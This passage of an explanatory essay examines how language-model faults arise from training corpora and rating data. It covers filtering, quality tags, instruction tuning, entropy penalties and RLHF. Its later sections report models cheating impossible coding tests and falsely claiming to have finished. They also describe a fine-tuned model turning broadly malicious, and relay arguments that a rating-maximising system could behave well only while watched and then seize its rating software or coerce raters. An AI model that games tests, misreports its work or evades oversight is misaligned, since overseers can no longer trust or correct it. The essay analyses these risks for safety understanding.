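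Asking a model the same question several times helps distinguish guesses from errors learned from the corpus. A model that is guessing a birthday gives different dates, as DeepSeek-V3 did, whereas a model that has learned a common myth repeats it. The test can mislead, however, because limited capability also produces repeated errors. Asked ten times how many Ds there are in "DEEPSEEK", DeepSeek-V3 always answered 2 or 3, although the right answer is 1. The web presumably contains few false claims about the letters in "DEEPSEEK", so the model probably did not learn this error from its corpus. Kalai and colleagues report that DeepSeek-R1, a related model that spells the word out step by step, counts reliably.

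### A change inside one model that lowers the loss on bad advice

Comparisons between models of different sizes always allow other explanations, because size changes many things at once. Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025) avoided this problem in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* by changing one thing inside OpenAI's GPT-4o and measuring the loss before and after.

They first used a second network, a sparse autoencoder, to break down GPT-4o's internal activity into a small selection from 2.1 million directions, called features. One feature, which they named the "toxic persona", was most active on quotations from morally questionable characters. When they added a multiple of this direction to the activity in a middle layer, a method called steering, GPT-4o answered like a comically evil character.

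Wang and colleagues measured the loss on answers to requests for advice in eight fields, including health, law and car maintenance. GPT-4o had written 6,000 requests for each field, as well as correct, subtly wrong and obviously wrong answers. Steering towards the toxic persona lowered the loss on every set of incorrect advice and raised it on almost every set of correct advice. They could also use the change in loss to classify advice as correct or incorrect. The area under the precision–recall curve, where 1 is perfect, was 0.82 for individual prompts and 0.91 for averages over 6,000 prompts. The result for individual prompts is less impressive than it looks, because there were two incorrect sets for every correct one, and guessing would score about 0.67 if the aim is to detect incorrect advice.

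This is the most direct evidence that better prediction and worse behavior can occur together in a large model. The rest of the network and the texts stayed the same, so neither model size nor a change of prompt can explain the difference in loss. The mismatch is also known, because Wang and colleagues asked for the bad advice themselves.

The identity for the loss implies that some change to the model would lower its loss on bad advice. It is surprising that a change as general as adopting an evil character does so. After training on incorrect car advice, GPT-4o suggested robbing a bank when asked for ways to make money quickly. Wang and colleagues suggest that GPT-4o learned to imitate evil characters from its original training text, and that training on bad advice strengthens these characters because they make the bad answers more probable.

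The model did not copy the suggestion to rob a bank from the car advice, which contained nothing of the kind. The loss on that advice does not depend on how the model answers questions about making money, so a model could reach the floor whether or not it suggested crimes. A faulty corpus can therefore lead to faults that it does not contain, and the target mismatch on the corpus's own questions would not reveal them.

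It is uncertain how much of this applies to text written by people. When Wang and colleagues trained GPT-4o on human-written data, the toxic persona was not very active, and bad data led to only slightly more misconduct than good data, and not consistently. Most of the misconduct came from models that had become somewhat incoherent. After the researchers excluded those models, under 1% of answers were malicious.

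In *The Unequal Influence of Bad Advice*, Paulo, Jaburi and colleagues (2026) trained smaller public models on three of the same sets of advice, and all of them became broadly misaligned. They regard the persona account as one possible explanation. One model trained on bad career advice gave misaligned answers about 45% of the time. Removing a random fifth of the examples made almost no difference. Removing the fifth they estimated to be most influential lowered the rate to about 40%, and removing the least influential fifth raised it to almost 55%. The loss on a training example was a poor guide to its influence, so a developer could not use it to find the most damaging examples, although a lower loss on a whole set of bad advice may help to explain why a model changes.

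### Two unmeasured distributions

For Codex and TruthfulQA, nobody measured how often the training text contains the faults in similar contexts. Corpora that contain a myth at very different rates could each produce a model that repeats it in 60% of its answers.

| Share of the myth in the corpus | Why the model repeats it 60% of the time | Effect of matching the corpus better |
|---|---|---|
| 30% | the model has learned the corpus badly | falls to 30% |
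| 60% | it imitates the corpus accurately | none |
| 90% | it has not yet learned how common the myth is | rises to 90% |

In the top row, half of the problem is an ordinary error that further training would fix, but further training would make the problem in the bottom row worse. Testing a larger model helps to distinguish the rows, but a larger model may also recognise more contexts, as in the mirror example, and this may reverse the trend even if the corpus stays the same.

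Planting errors in a corpus solves this problem for small models. For a large model whose training text is public, a developer could search the text for the myth and compare its frequency with the model's answers. This would be laborious, because someone has to decide which passages resemble the prompt, and the count depends on that decision. For example, a passage that mentions seven years of bad luck may repeat the superstition, explain it or mock it.

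The intended distribution is just as uncertain. Lin and colleagues count only literal truth about the real world, so they treat an answer that is right according to folklore as false. They asked GPT-3 for a reasonable defence if you suspect that someone is a vampire in real life, and it recommended inviting the person in and staking them. The designers of a medical chatbot would object to that answer, but the designers of a storytelling game might want it. Chen and colleagues likewise assume that a programmer whose code contains bugs wants the next function to be correct. This is nearly always true, but a teacher preparing an exercise on finding bugs would want Codex to continue with buggy code, as it did.

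## Changing what the model is trained to match

A developer who suspects that a model's faults come from its corpus can test this by changing the target. If a fault is part of the reducible gap, more training on the same corpus should remove it, and the loss on that corpus should fall as the answers improve. If the fault comes from target mismatch, the answers should improve only when the target changes. The loss on the old corpus should then rise, because a model that writes as its designers want predicts the faulty corpus less well than a model that imitates it. The developer needs to see better answers along with the higher loss, since damaging the model also raises the loss.

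### Filtering the corpus

The simplest change is to delete bad text before training. Suppose a filter keeps passage x with probability k(x) and keeps a share Z of the text overall. The filtered corpus then has the distribution p′(x) = p(x) k(x)/Z. A model that matches it perfectly has a higher loss on the original corpus than a perfect model of the original, and the difference is

KL(p||p′) = ln Z − Σ p(x) ln k(x).

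A filter that deletes half of the text at random has k(x) = Z = 0.5, so the difference is zero and the target does not change. This fits the finding by Paulo and colleagues that removing a random fifth of a set of bad advice barely changed how often a model misbehaved.

The table applies the formula to the Canberra example, in which the corpus has "Sydney" 30% of the time and the designers want it 1% of the time. The filter deletes only passages with "Sydney", and each model's loss is at the floor for its filtered corpus. The last three columns are in nats.

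| Share of "Sydney" deleted | Probability of "Canberra" | Loss on filtered corpus | Loss on original corpus | Distance from the aim |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.70 | 0.611 | 0.611 | 0.309 |
| 50% | 0.82 | 0.466 | 0.656 | 0.154 |
| 90% | 0.96 | 0.171 | 0.987 | 0.017 |
| 99% | 0.996 | 0.028 | 1.640 | 0.003 |

As the filter gets stricter, the loss falls on the filtered corpus and rises on the original, so a reported loss means little unless the developer states which text it was measured on. Deleting every "Sydney" would go too far, because the model could no longer write a character who gets the capital wrong, and its distance from the aim would be infinite.

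Filtering is much less effective when most of the relevant passages are wrong. In the bull example, deleting 90% of the passages with "colour" raises the probability of "movement" only from 1% to 9%, because there were 99 wrong passages for every right one. To reach 99%, the filter would have to delete all but one in about 9,800 of the wrong passages, leaving hardly any text on the subject. Whoever builds the filter would also need to know the right answer, because a filter trained on the corpus to recognize normal text would be more likely to delete "movement".

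In Krestnikov's maths experiments, the smallest model preferred consistently false solutions less strongly when they made up 60% of the corpus instead of 80%. Deleting five of every eight false solutions from the 80% corpus would change the proportions by the same amount. Krestnikov trained the models separately on small artificial corpora, but we would expect this result if the fault lies in the target.

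On real web text, the filter that Kim and colleagues used improved accuracy on the benchmarks it was aimed at but not consistently on others. It therefore moved the training target toward text suited to those benchmarks, without making the corpus better for every purpose.

### Tagging text by quality

A developer can also keep the bad text and mark it. Before training, a person or a classifier tags each document, for example as "good" or "bad", and the software puts the tag in front of the text. The model learns how text continues after each tag. When people use the model, the software always puts the "good" tag first. Korbak and colleagues proposed pre-training language models this way in 2023.

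Suppose a classifier tags 90% of the passages that say "Canberra" as good and 90% of those that say "Sydney" as bad. The table compares a model trained without tags to one trained on the tagged corpus. The second model's loss depends on which tag comes before the text. Both models match their training text perfectly. Losses and distances are in nats.

| Training and use | Probability of "Canberra" | Loss on original corpus | Distance from the aim |
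|---|---|---|---|
| no tags at all | 0.70 | 0.611 | 0.309 |
| tags in training, each passage has its own tag | 0.95 after "good", 0.21 after "bad" | 0.295 | varies with the tag |
| tags in training, always "good" in use | 0.95 | 0.960 | 0.021 |

The second row has a lower loss than the old floor because a tag gives the model extra context, which lowers the floor. The third row shows the same model with one tag for everything. It predicts the original corpus worse than an untagged model does, but its answers are much closer to what the designers want. A developer who tests a tagged model with the correct tags could therefore miss the increase in loss that would appear if they tested it as customers use it.

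Deleting every passage tagged "bad" would also give "Canberra" a probability of 0.95, so the two methods produce the same text once the model reaches the loss floor. Before then they differ, because a model trained with tags can still learn spelling, grammar and correct facts from a document that is bad in some other way. It also learns to write bad text, and will do so after the "bad" tag, or perhaps after a prompt that resembles bad text closely enough to outweigh a tag marking good text.

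Ordinary text already contains cues that work somewhat like tags. For example, Codex wrote better code when its prompt contained correct examples than when it contained buggy ones. An instruction to write correct code helped much less, possibly because such instructions don't reliably indicate code quality on GitHub. Deliberate tagging adds a reliable marker of good text where the corpus lacks one.

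The link is only as reliable as the tags. If the classifier is again right 90% of the time, "movement" has a probability of only 8% after the "good" tag in the bull example. A classifier that judged by style would do even worse, because it would tag a well-written encyclopaedia article "good" whether or not the article repeated the myth.

### Training on demonstrations

Developers can also create the text they want instead of sorting existing text. People or other models answer a wide range of requests, and the developers continue training the model on these demonstrations with the same cross-entropy loss. When the requests are instructions, this is called instruction tuning. The identity for the loss still holds, with the distribution of the demonstrations in place of the corpus distribution. Training therefore moves the model towards the way the demonstrators answer, and the model would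 learn their consistent errors too.

Cao, Valiant and Liang (2025), in *On the Entropy Calibration of Language Models*, measured what instruction tuning does to the loss on ordinary human text. They call a model entropy-calibrated if the entropy of the text it writes equals its loss on human text:

−E[ln q(text written by the model)] = −E[ln q(text written by people)].

A model at the floor passes this test because both sides equal H(p). The test is harder than the comparison by Scheibner and colleagues because the model has to continue from its own text, including any mistakes, while their models were given human text at every step.

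Cao and colleagues tested 19 untuned models with 410 million to 72 billion parameters. The models continued the openings of Wikipedia passages, Reddit stories and solutions to programming problems for up to 1,024 tokens. As the text got longer, the loss on the human continuations stayed level or fell slightly, but the entropy of the models' own continuations was higher than the loss and kept rising. In the worst cases, the models' text was incoherent.

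Their explanation is that a model occasionally produces something it has rarely seen, which puts it in an unfamiliar context and makes further odd tokens likely. In a simplified version, any token that the model saw exactly once in training derails it. The chance of producing such a token falls with the number of training tokens, m, in proportion to

m^(1/α − 1).

The constant α describes how quickly frequencies fall from common words to rare ones. It is about 1 for the prose and 1.5 for the code, so the predicted exponent is close to zero for prose and −0.33 for code. Cao and colleagues fitted similar exponents to real models: between about 0 and −0.13 for prose, depending on the model family, and between −0.2 and −0.35 for code. With an exponent of −0.1, reducing the problem tenfold would take ten billion times as much data. Cao and colleagues say that three datasets are too few to establish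 the connection firmly.

A developer cannot conclude that a fault comes from the corpus just because it persists as models grow. Text from large models becomes steadily less coherent over a thousand tokens, almost as much as text from small ones. Human writing does not lose coherence this way, so the fault comes from the gap between model and corpus.

Instruction tuning lowered the entropy and raised the loss on human text. In the Qwen2.5 family, both changes were bigger for larger models, and the largest tuned models had an entropy below their loss. The changes did not grow with model size in every family. Cao and colleagues show the changes only in plots. For Llama 3, tuning seemed to make the calibration worse, but they suspect a problem with how their software split the text into tokens. Sampling from the untuned models at temperatures from 0.95 down to 0.8 also lowered the entropy and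 raised the loss.

Changing the target should raise the loss, as the study found, but the evidence is incomplete because the study did not test whether the tuned models' answers were more accurate. Companies often tune models on ratings as well as demonstrations, so the effect of demonstrations alone is unclear.

The loss also cannot show whether a model has lost variation that designers wanted. Suppose tuning raises the probability of the more common word from 0.7 to 0.9 in both the sofa and Canberra examples. The loss on the original corpus rises from 0.611 to 0.765 nats in each. For Canberra, the distance from the aim falls from 0.309 to 0.071 nats. For the sofa, it rises from zero to 0.154 nats, because the designers were happy with "couch" 30% of the time. Cao and colleagues treat the rise in loss as a drop in diversity, following an earlier definition that measures diversity by the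 loss on reference text. By that definition, a model also becomes less diverse when it names Sydney as the capital less often.

They prove that coherent long texts do not in principle require a higher loss. Their procedure makes the new probability of each candidate token x proportional to

exp( (1 + a) ln q(x) − a F(x) ),

where F(x) is the expected entropy of everything the model would write after x. If a is positive, tokens that lead to unpredictable text become less likely. The procedure chooses a at each position to minimise the loss on human text. Since a = 0 gives back the original model, the best choice cannot have a higher loss. At the minimum, the slope of the loss with respect to a is zero, and this condition makes the entropy and the loss equal, apart from errors in estimating F. The procedure is impractical, because it needs a separate predictor of F for every position and every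 possible token.

A procedure like this would not reduce target mismatch. In the bull example, a perfect imitator's loss and entropy are both 0.056 nats, so it is already calibrated. Better imitation can fix instability in long texts, because that instability is a failure to imitate, but removing the myth requires moving away from the corpus, which necessarily raises the loss on it.

### Penalising entropy

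Demonstrations usually contain one answer to each question, even when many would be correct. Cross-entropy depends only on the probability of the demonstrated answer, however the remaining probability is split between other correct answers and wrong ones. In the counterexample by Dhanakshirur and colleagues, training selects a model that is wrong a quarter of the time over one that is never wrong, because the first happens to give more probability to the particular answers in the demonstrations.

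Their remedy is to add a penalty for entropy to the loss on each demonstrated answer y:

−ln q(y) + λ H(q).

The number λ sets the strength of the penalty. In the counterexample, the model that is never wrong has an entropy of 0.69 nats because it divides its probability between two answers. The other model uses all three answers and has an entropy of 0.90 nats. Their losses on the demonstrations are 0.69 and 0.47 nats respectively, so training favors the model that is never wrong only when λ is above about 1.08.

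The experiments penalize ordinary entropy, token by token, with a fixed λ, but the general theorem uses a different penalty. As the data grow, the theorem's penalty approaches the number of answers with nonzero probability, and its strength increases without limit. The theorem also assumes that every demonstration is correct and that the candidate models have only finitely many patterns of possible answers. It therefore motivates the method but does not guarantee the experimental results.

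Dhanakshirur and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen2.5 models on 1,000 problems from each of two maths datasets and on 300 small programming tasks. The table shows accuracy on new problems, averaged over five training runs for maths and three for programming.

| Test | Parameters | Cross-entropy alone | Best result with penalty | λ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K (school maths) | 1.5 billion | 49.1% | 58.2% | 8 |
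| MBPP (short Python programs) | 1.5 billion | 52.7% | 57.1% | 1 |
| MATH (competition maths) | 7 billion | 42.0% | 47.2% | 4 |

Every penalty setting tested beat plain cross-entropy on average, so a lucky choice of λ is unlikely to explain the gains. But the paper compares the settings on the same test problems from which it reports the best result, and two of the tests had only 200 problems. The gain on MATH is about ten problems. On MBPP, the advantage shrank to about one point at λ = 6. These results also compare two ways of fine-tuning, so they do not show whether either improved on the model before fine-tuning.

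When the demonstrations contained only the final answer, most of the gain disappeared, which also supports the explanation. There is usually one right final answer but many ways to reach it, so the penalty helped where the demonstrations left out other correct possibilities.

The results are different if the demonstrations contain mistakes. The next table shows the probabilities that minimise the penalised loss for λ = 1 in the three examples with two words, when the corpus is treated as a set of demonstrations. Distances are in nats.

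| Word | Without penalty | With penalty | Distance from the aim without penalty | Distance with penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| sofa | 0.70 | 0.90 | 0 | 0.15 |
| Canberra | 0.70 | 0.90 | 0.31 | 0.07 |
| movement | 0.01 | 0.001 | 4.50 | 6.52 |

The penalty strengthens whatever is most common, much as a low temperature does. It removes minority mistakes, along with some harmless variety, and makes a majority mistake almost universal. Someone still has to specify that "movement" is right.

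### Ratings as a new target

For many requests, people find it easier to judge an answer than to write one. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF, annotators compare or rate a model's answers, and a second network, the reward model, learns to predict their judgements. The language model is then trained to produce answers with high predicted ratings rather than to match a body of text. However, a reward model that fits the ratings perfectly has learned what annotators choose, including choices they would regret, and its loss doesn't distinguish those choices from the rest.

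*RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues, 2026) draws on decades of survey research to question whether ratings measure preferences at all. When researchers asked people the same political question months apart, many gave almost unrelated answers, which suggests that they had no opinion and answered out of politeness. In other cases, people form a preference on the spot, and the wording affects it. For example, they choose differently when a treatment is described as having a "90% survival rate" than when it is described as having a "10% mortality rate", although the two mean the same thing.

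Ghafouri and colleagues accept that clear differences in quality between two answers probably produce stable judgements. They are concerned with questions about values, such as whether an answer is harmful or politically neutral. In two datasets of human feedback, PRISM and PluriHarms, they found that annotators' inconsistency leaned in one direction. Removing the most inconsistent annotators changed the majority verdict on harm for 18.6% of prompts and shifted the mean rating by 13.2 points on a 100-point scale.

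These figures show that the target depends heavily on who supplies the ratings, but they are harder to interpret as a measure of error. A five-to-four vote flips if two of the five are removed, so removing annotators at random would also change some verdicts. Random error can also shift a mean when the scale is bounded. Suppose two thirds of annotators would always rate a prompt 80 for harm, and the rest carelessly pick numbers uniformly at random from 0 to 100. The mean is 70, and removing the careless third raises it to 80. The comparison also does not establish that the new verdicts are better, because nobody has an independent list of which prompts are harmful. Some inconsistent annotators may have found the questions difficult.

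Consistency checks find annotators whose answers vary, so they mainly detect random error. They cannot detect annotators who reliably measure the wrong thing. Ghafouri and colleagues give the example of the word "helpful", which may mean informative to one annotator and emotionally supportive to another. If the designers meant "informative", the second annotator's ratings contain a consistent error, but that annotator could still pass the check by answering repeated questions the same way each time. Finding the problem requires comparing how groups of annotators use the scale, or asking them what they think the word means.

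How developers combine ratings also affects what the model is trained to match. According to Ghafouri and colleagues, reward models usually learn to predict the majority label. If 40% of annotators prefer a confident wrong answer to a hesitant right one, using the majority label removes their mistake, but if 60% do, the wrong answer is labeled the winner every time. The same thing happens in the 2 + 3 × 4 example, where most people made the same mistake.

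### Could systematic errors in ratings be catastrophic?

In *List of Lethalities* (2022), Eliezer Yudkowsky writes that human raters make "regular, compactly describable, predictable errors", so the best explanation of their ratings also predicts those errors. A system that learned the ratings perfectly would know which answers people overrate. If it also perfectly maximised the ratings, it would seek those answers out, which Yudkowsky expects would kill the raters.

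The first half of the argument follows because a reward model that predicts a consistent error in the ratings has a lower loss than one that does not. A language model learns a common myth for the same reason. The second half assumes far more than accurate learning, because it requires a system that searches all possible actions for the one with the highest rating and is capable enough to find actions no rater has seen.

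*On the lethality of biased human reward ratings* (Tyre and Wentworth, 2023) is a dialogue between Eli Tyre and the alignment researcher John Wentworth. Tyre accepts that a reward model will be wrong in some places and that people would lose something there, but he asks why a model that is slightly wrong in a predictable direction should be catastrophic.

The experiments with wrong labels seem to support him, because digit classifiers and a language model trained on rewards still did well when most of the recorded answers were wrong. These results suggest that modest errors in ratings would cause a modest fall in performance. But Khan and Misri's classifier lost about twice as much accuracy from consistent errors as from random ones, so the evidence is less reassuring about errors that follow a rule.

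A bigger difference between the label experiments and Yudkowsky's case is that researchers tested the digit classifiers on new images similar to those in training, and nothing searched for images the network would misjudge. Wentworth replies to Tyre that a reward model can be a little off, but it has to be approximately right everywhere. He thinks human ratings are spectacularly wrong in many situations, and that a system optimising them will find such situations.

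A calculation shows what "everywhere" contributes. Suppose the rating of every possible answer is within δ of its true value. The answer with the highest rating then has a true value of at least its rating minus δ. Its rating is at least that of the truly best answer, which in turn is at least the best answer's value minus δ. So

value of the chosen answer ≥ best possible value − 2δ,

however hard the system optimises. The proof needs only that no answer is overrated by more than δ and that the best one is not underrated by more than δ. Underrating a terrible answer does no harm, which is close to an exception that Wentworth mentions himself.

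A small average error gives no such protection. Suppose a model writes three kinds of answer. Good answers make up 89.9% of its output, and their true value and rating are both 1. Poor answers make up 10%, and their value and rating are both 0. The remaining 0.1% look excellent but do serious damage, with a value of −10 and a rating of 2. On average, the ratings are too high by only 0.012. Suppose training then multiplies the probability of each answer by exp(s × rating) and rescales the probabilities to sum to 1. This is the optimal solution when developers reward high ratings but penalize KL divergence from the starting model, and s is larger when the penalty is weaker.

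| Strength of optimisation, s | Share of damaging answers | Average rating | Average true value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.1% | 0.90 | 0.89 |
| 1 | 0.3% | 0.96 | 0.93 |
| 5 | 14% | 1.14 | −0.56 |
| 10 | 96% | 1.96 | −9.57 |

At s = 0, the model only imitates its earlier output, so the error in the ratings has no effect. Light optimisation makes the answers better, because it mostly replaces poor answers with good ones. Strong optimisation makes them far worse, while the average rating keeps rising. Tyre's expectation is right for the top two rows and Wentworth's for the bottom two, although the ratings are the same throughout. However, the example assumes that there is a rare answer that people badly overrate. Whether real ratings contain such answers, and whether a system could reach them, is an empirical question.

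Wentworth writes that Yudkowsky's claim, taken alone, is compatible with a system that learns from labelled examples of happy and unhappy people and then works as intended. The claim is about what happens if the system optimises hard for the labels. Wentworth gives a separate reason to expect that it would. Wherever high ratings differ from what people really want during training, a system that pursues ratings gets more reward, so training favours pursuing them. Once powerful enough, such a system might take over the rating software or force the raters to approve.

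Tyre doubts that training would produce an aim that pure. Raters would strongly penalise any attempt to seize control of them in a simulated test, and he expects a system to learn that harming people is bad before it has a detailed model of how the ratings are produced. Wentworth answers that a system with such a model could also recognise the simulation. It would behave well there because the real raters were watching from outside, but would lose that reason once it could control them. Tyre notices that his hope requires the system to generalise far enough from many examples to learn a rule against harming people, but not so far that it learns that only ratings matter. The dialogue offers no experiment to show where a real system would stop generalising.

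*Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026), from the UK's AI Security Institute, makes much weaker assumptions. It considers AI systems that do research on making later systems safe, have no hidden plans and do not take over anything. But human judgement is systematically flawed on some research questions, such as how much an experiment reveals about a more advanced system. On those questions, training on human approval favours mistakes that reviewers miss.

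As a hypothetical example of this selection, suppose 8% of a system's reports contain an obvious mistake and 2% contain a mistake that reviewers never notice. If reviewers reject 90% of the reports with obvious mistakes and the system learns to write only reports like those they accept, its error rate falls from 10% to 3%, but the share of its mistakes that reviewers never notice rises from 20% to 71%. Further review is then much less useful for finding the remaining mistakes.

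This might be tolerable in most research, because later work exposes earlier mistakes. Bowkis and colleagues argue that safety assessments are different, since a mistaken one could lead a developer to release a dangerous system before anyone finds the error. In their argument, the catastrophe comes from people relying on flawed judgements, whereas in Yudkowsky's it comes from the system pursuing ratings.

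Bowkis and colleagues support their concern with recent results from coding tasks that were impossible to solve. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat the tests 45% of the time by default, and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 falsely claimed to have finished in 29% of samples. Automatic rewards could also produce such behaviour, so the results do not show that raters' mistakes are to blame. Bowkis and colleagues add that many of these errors are still fairly easy to catch. A false claim of success is especially easy to recognise when the task is impossible, but the research questions that worry them have no such check.
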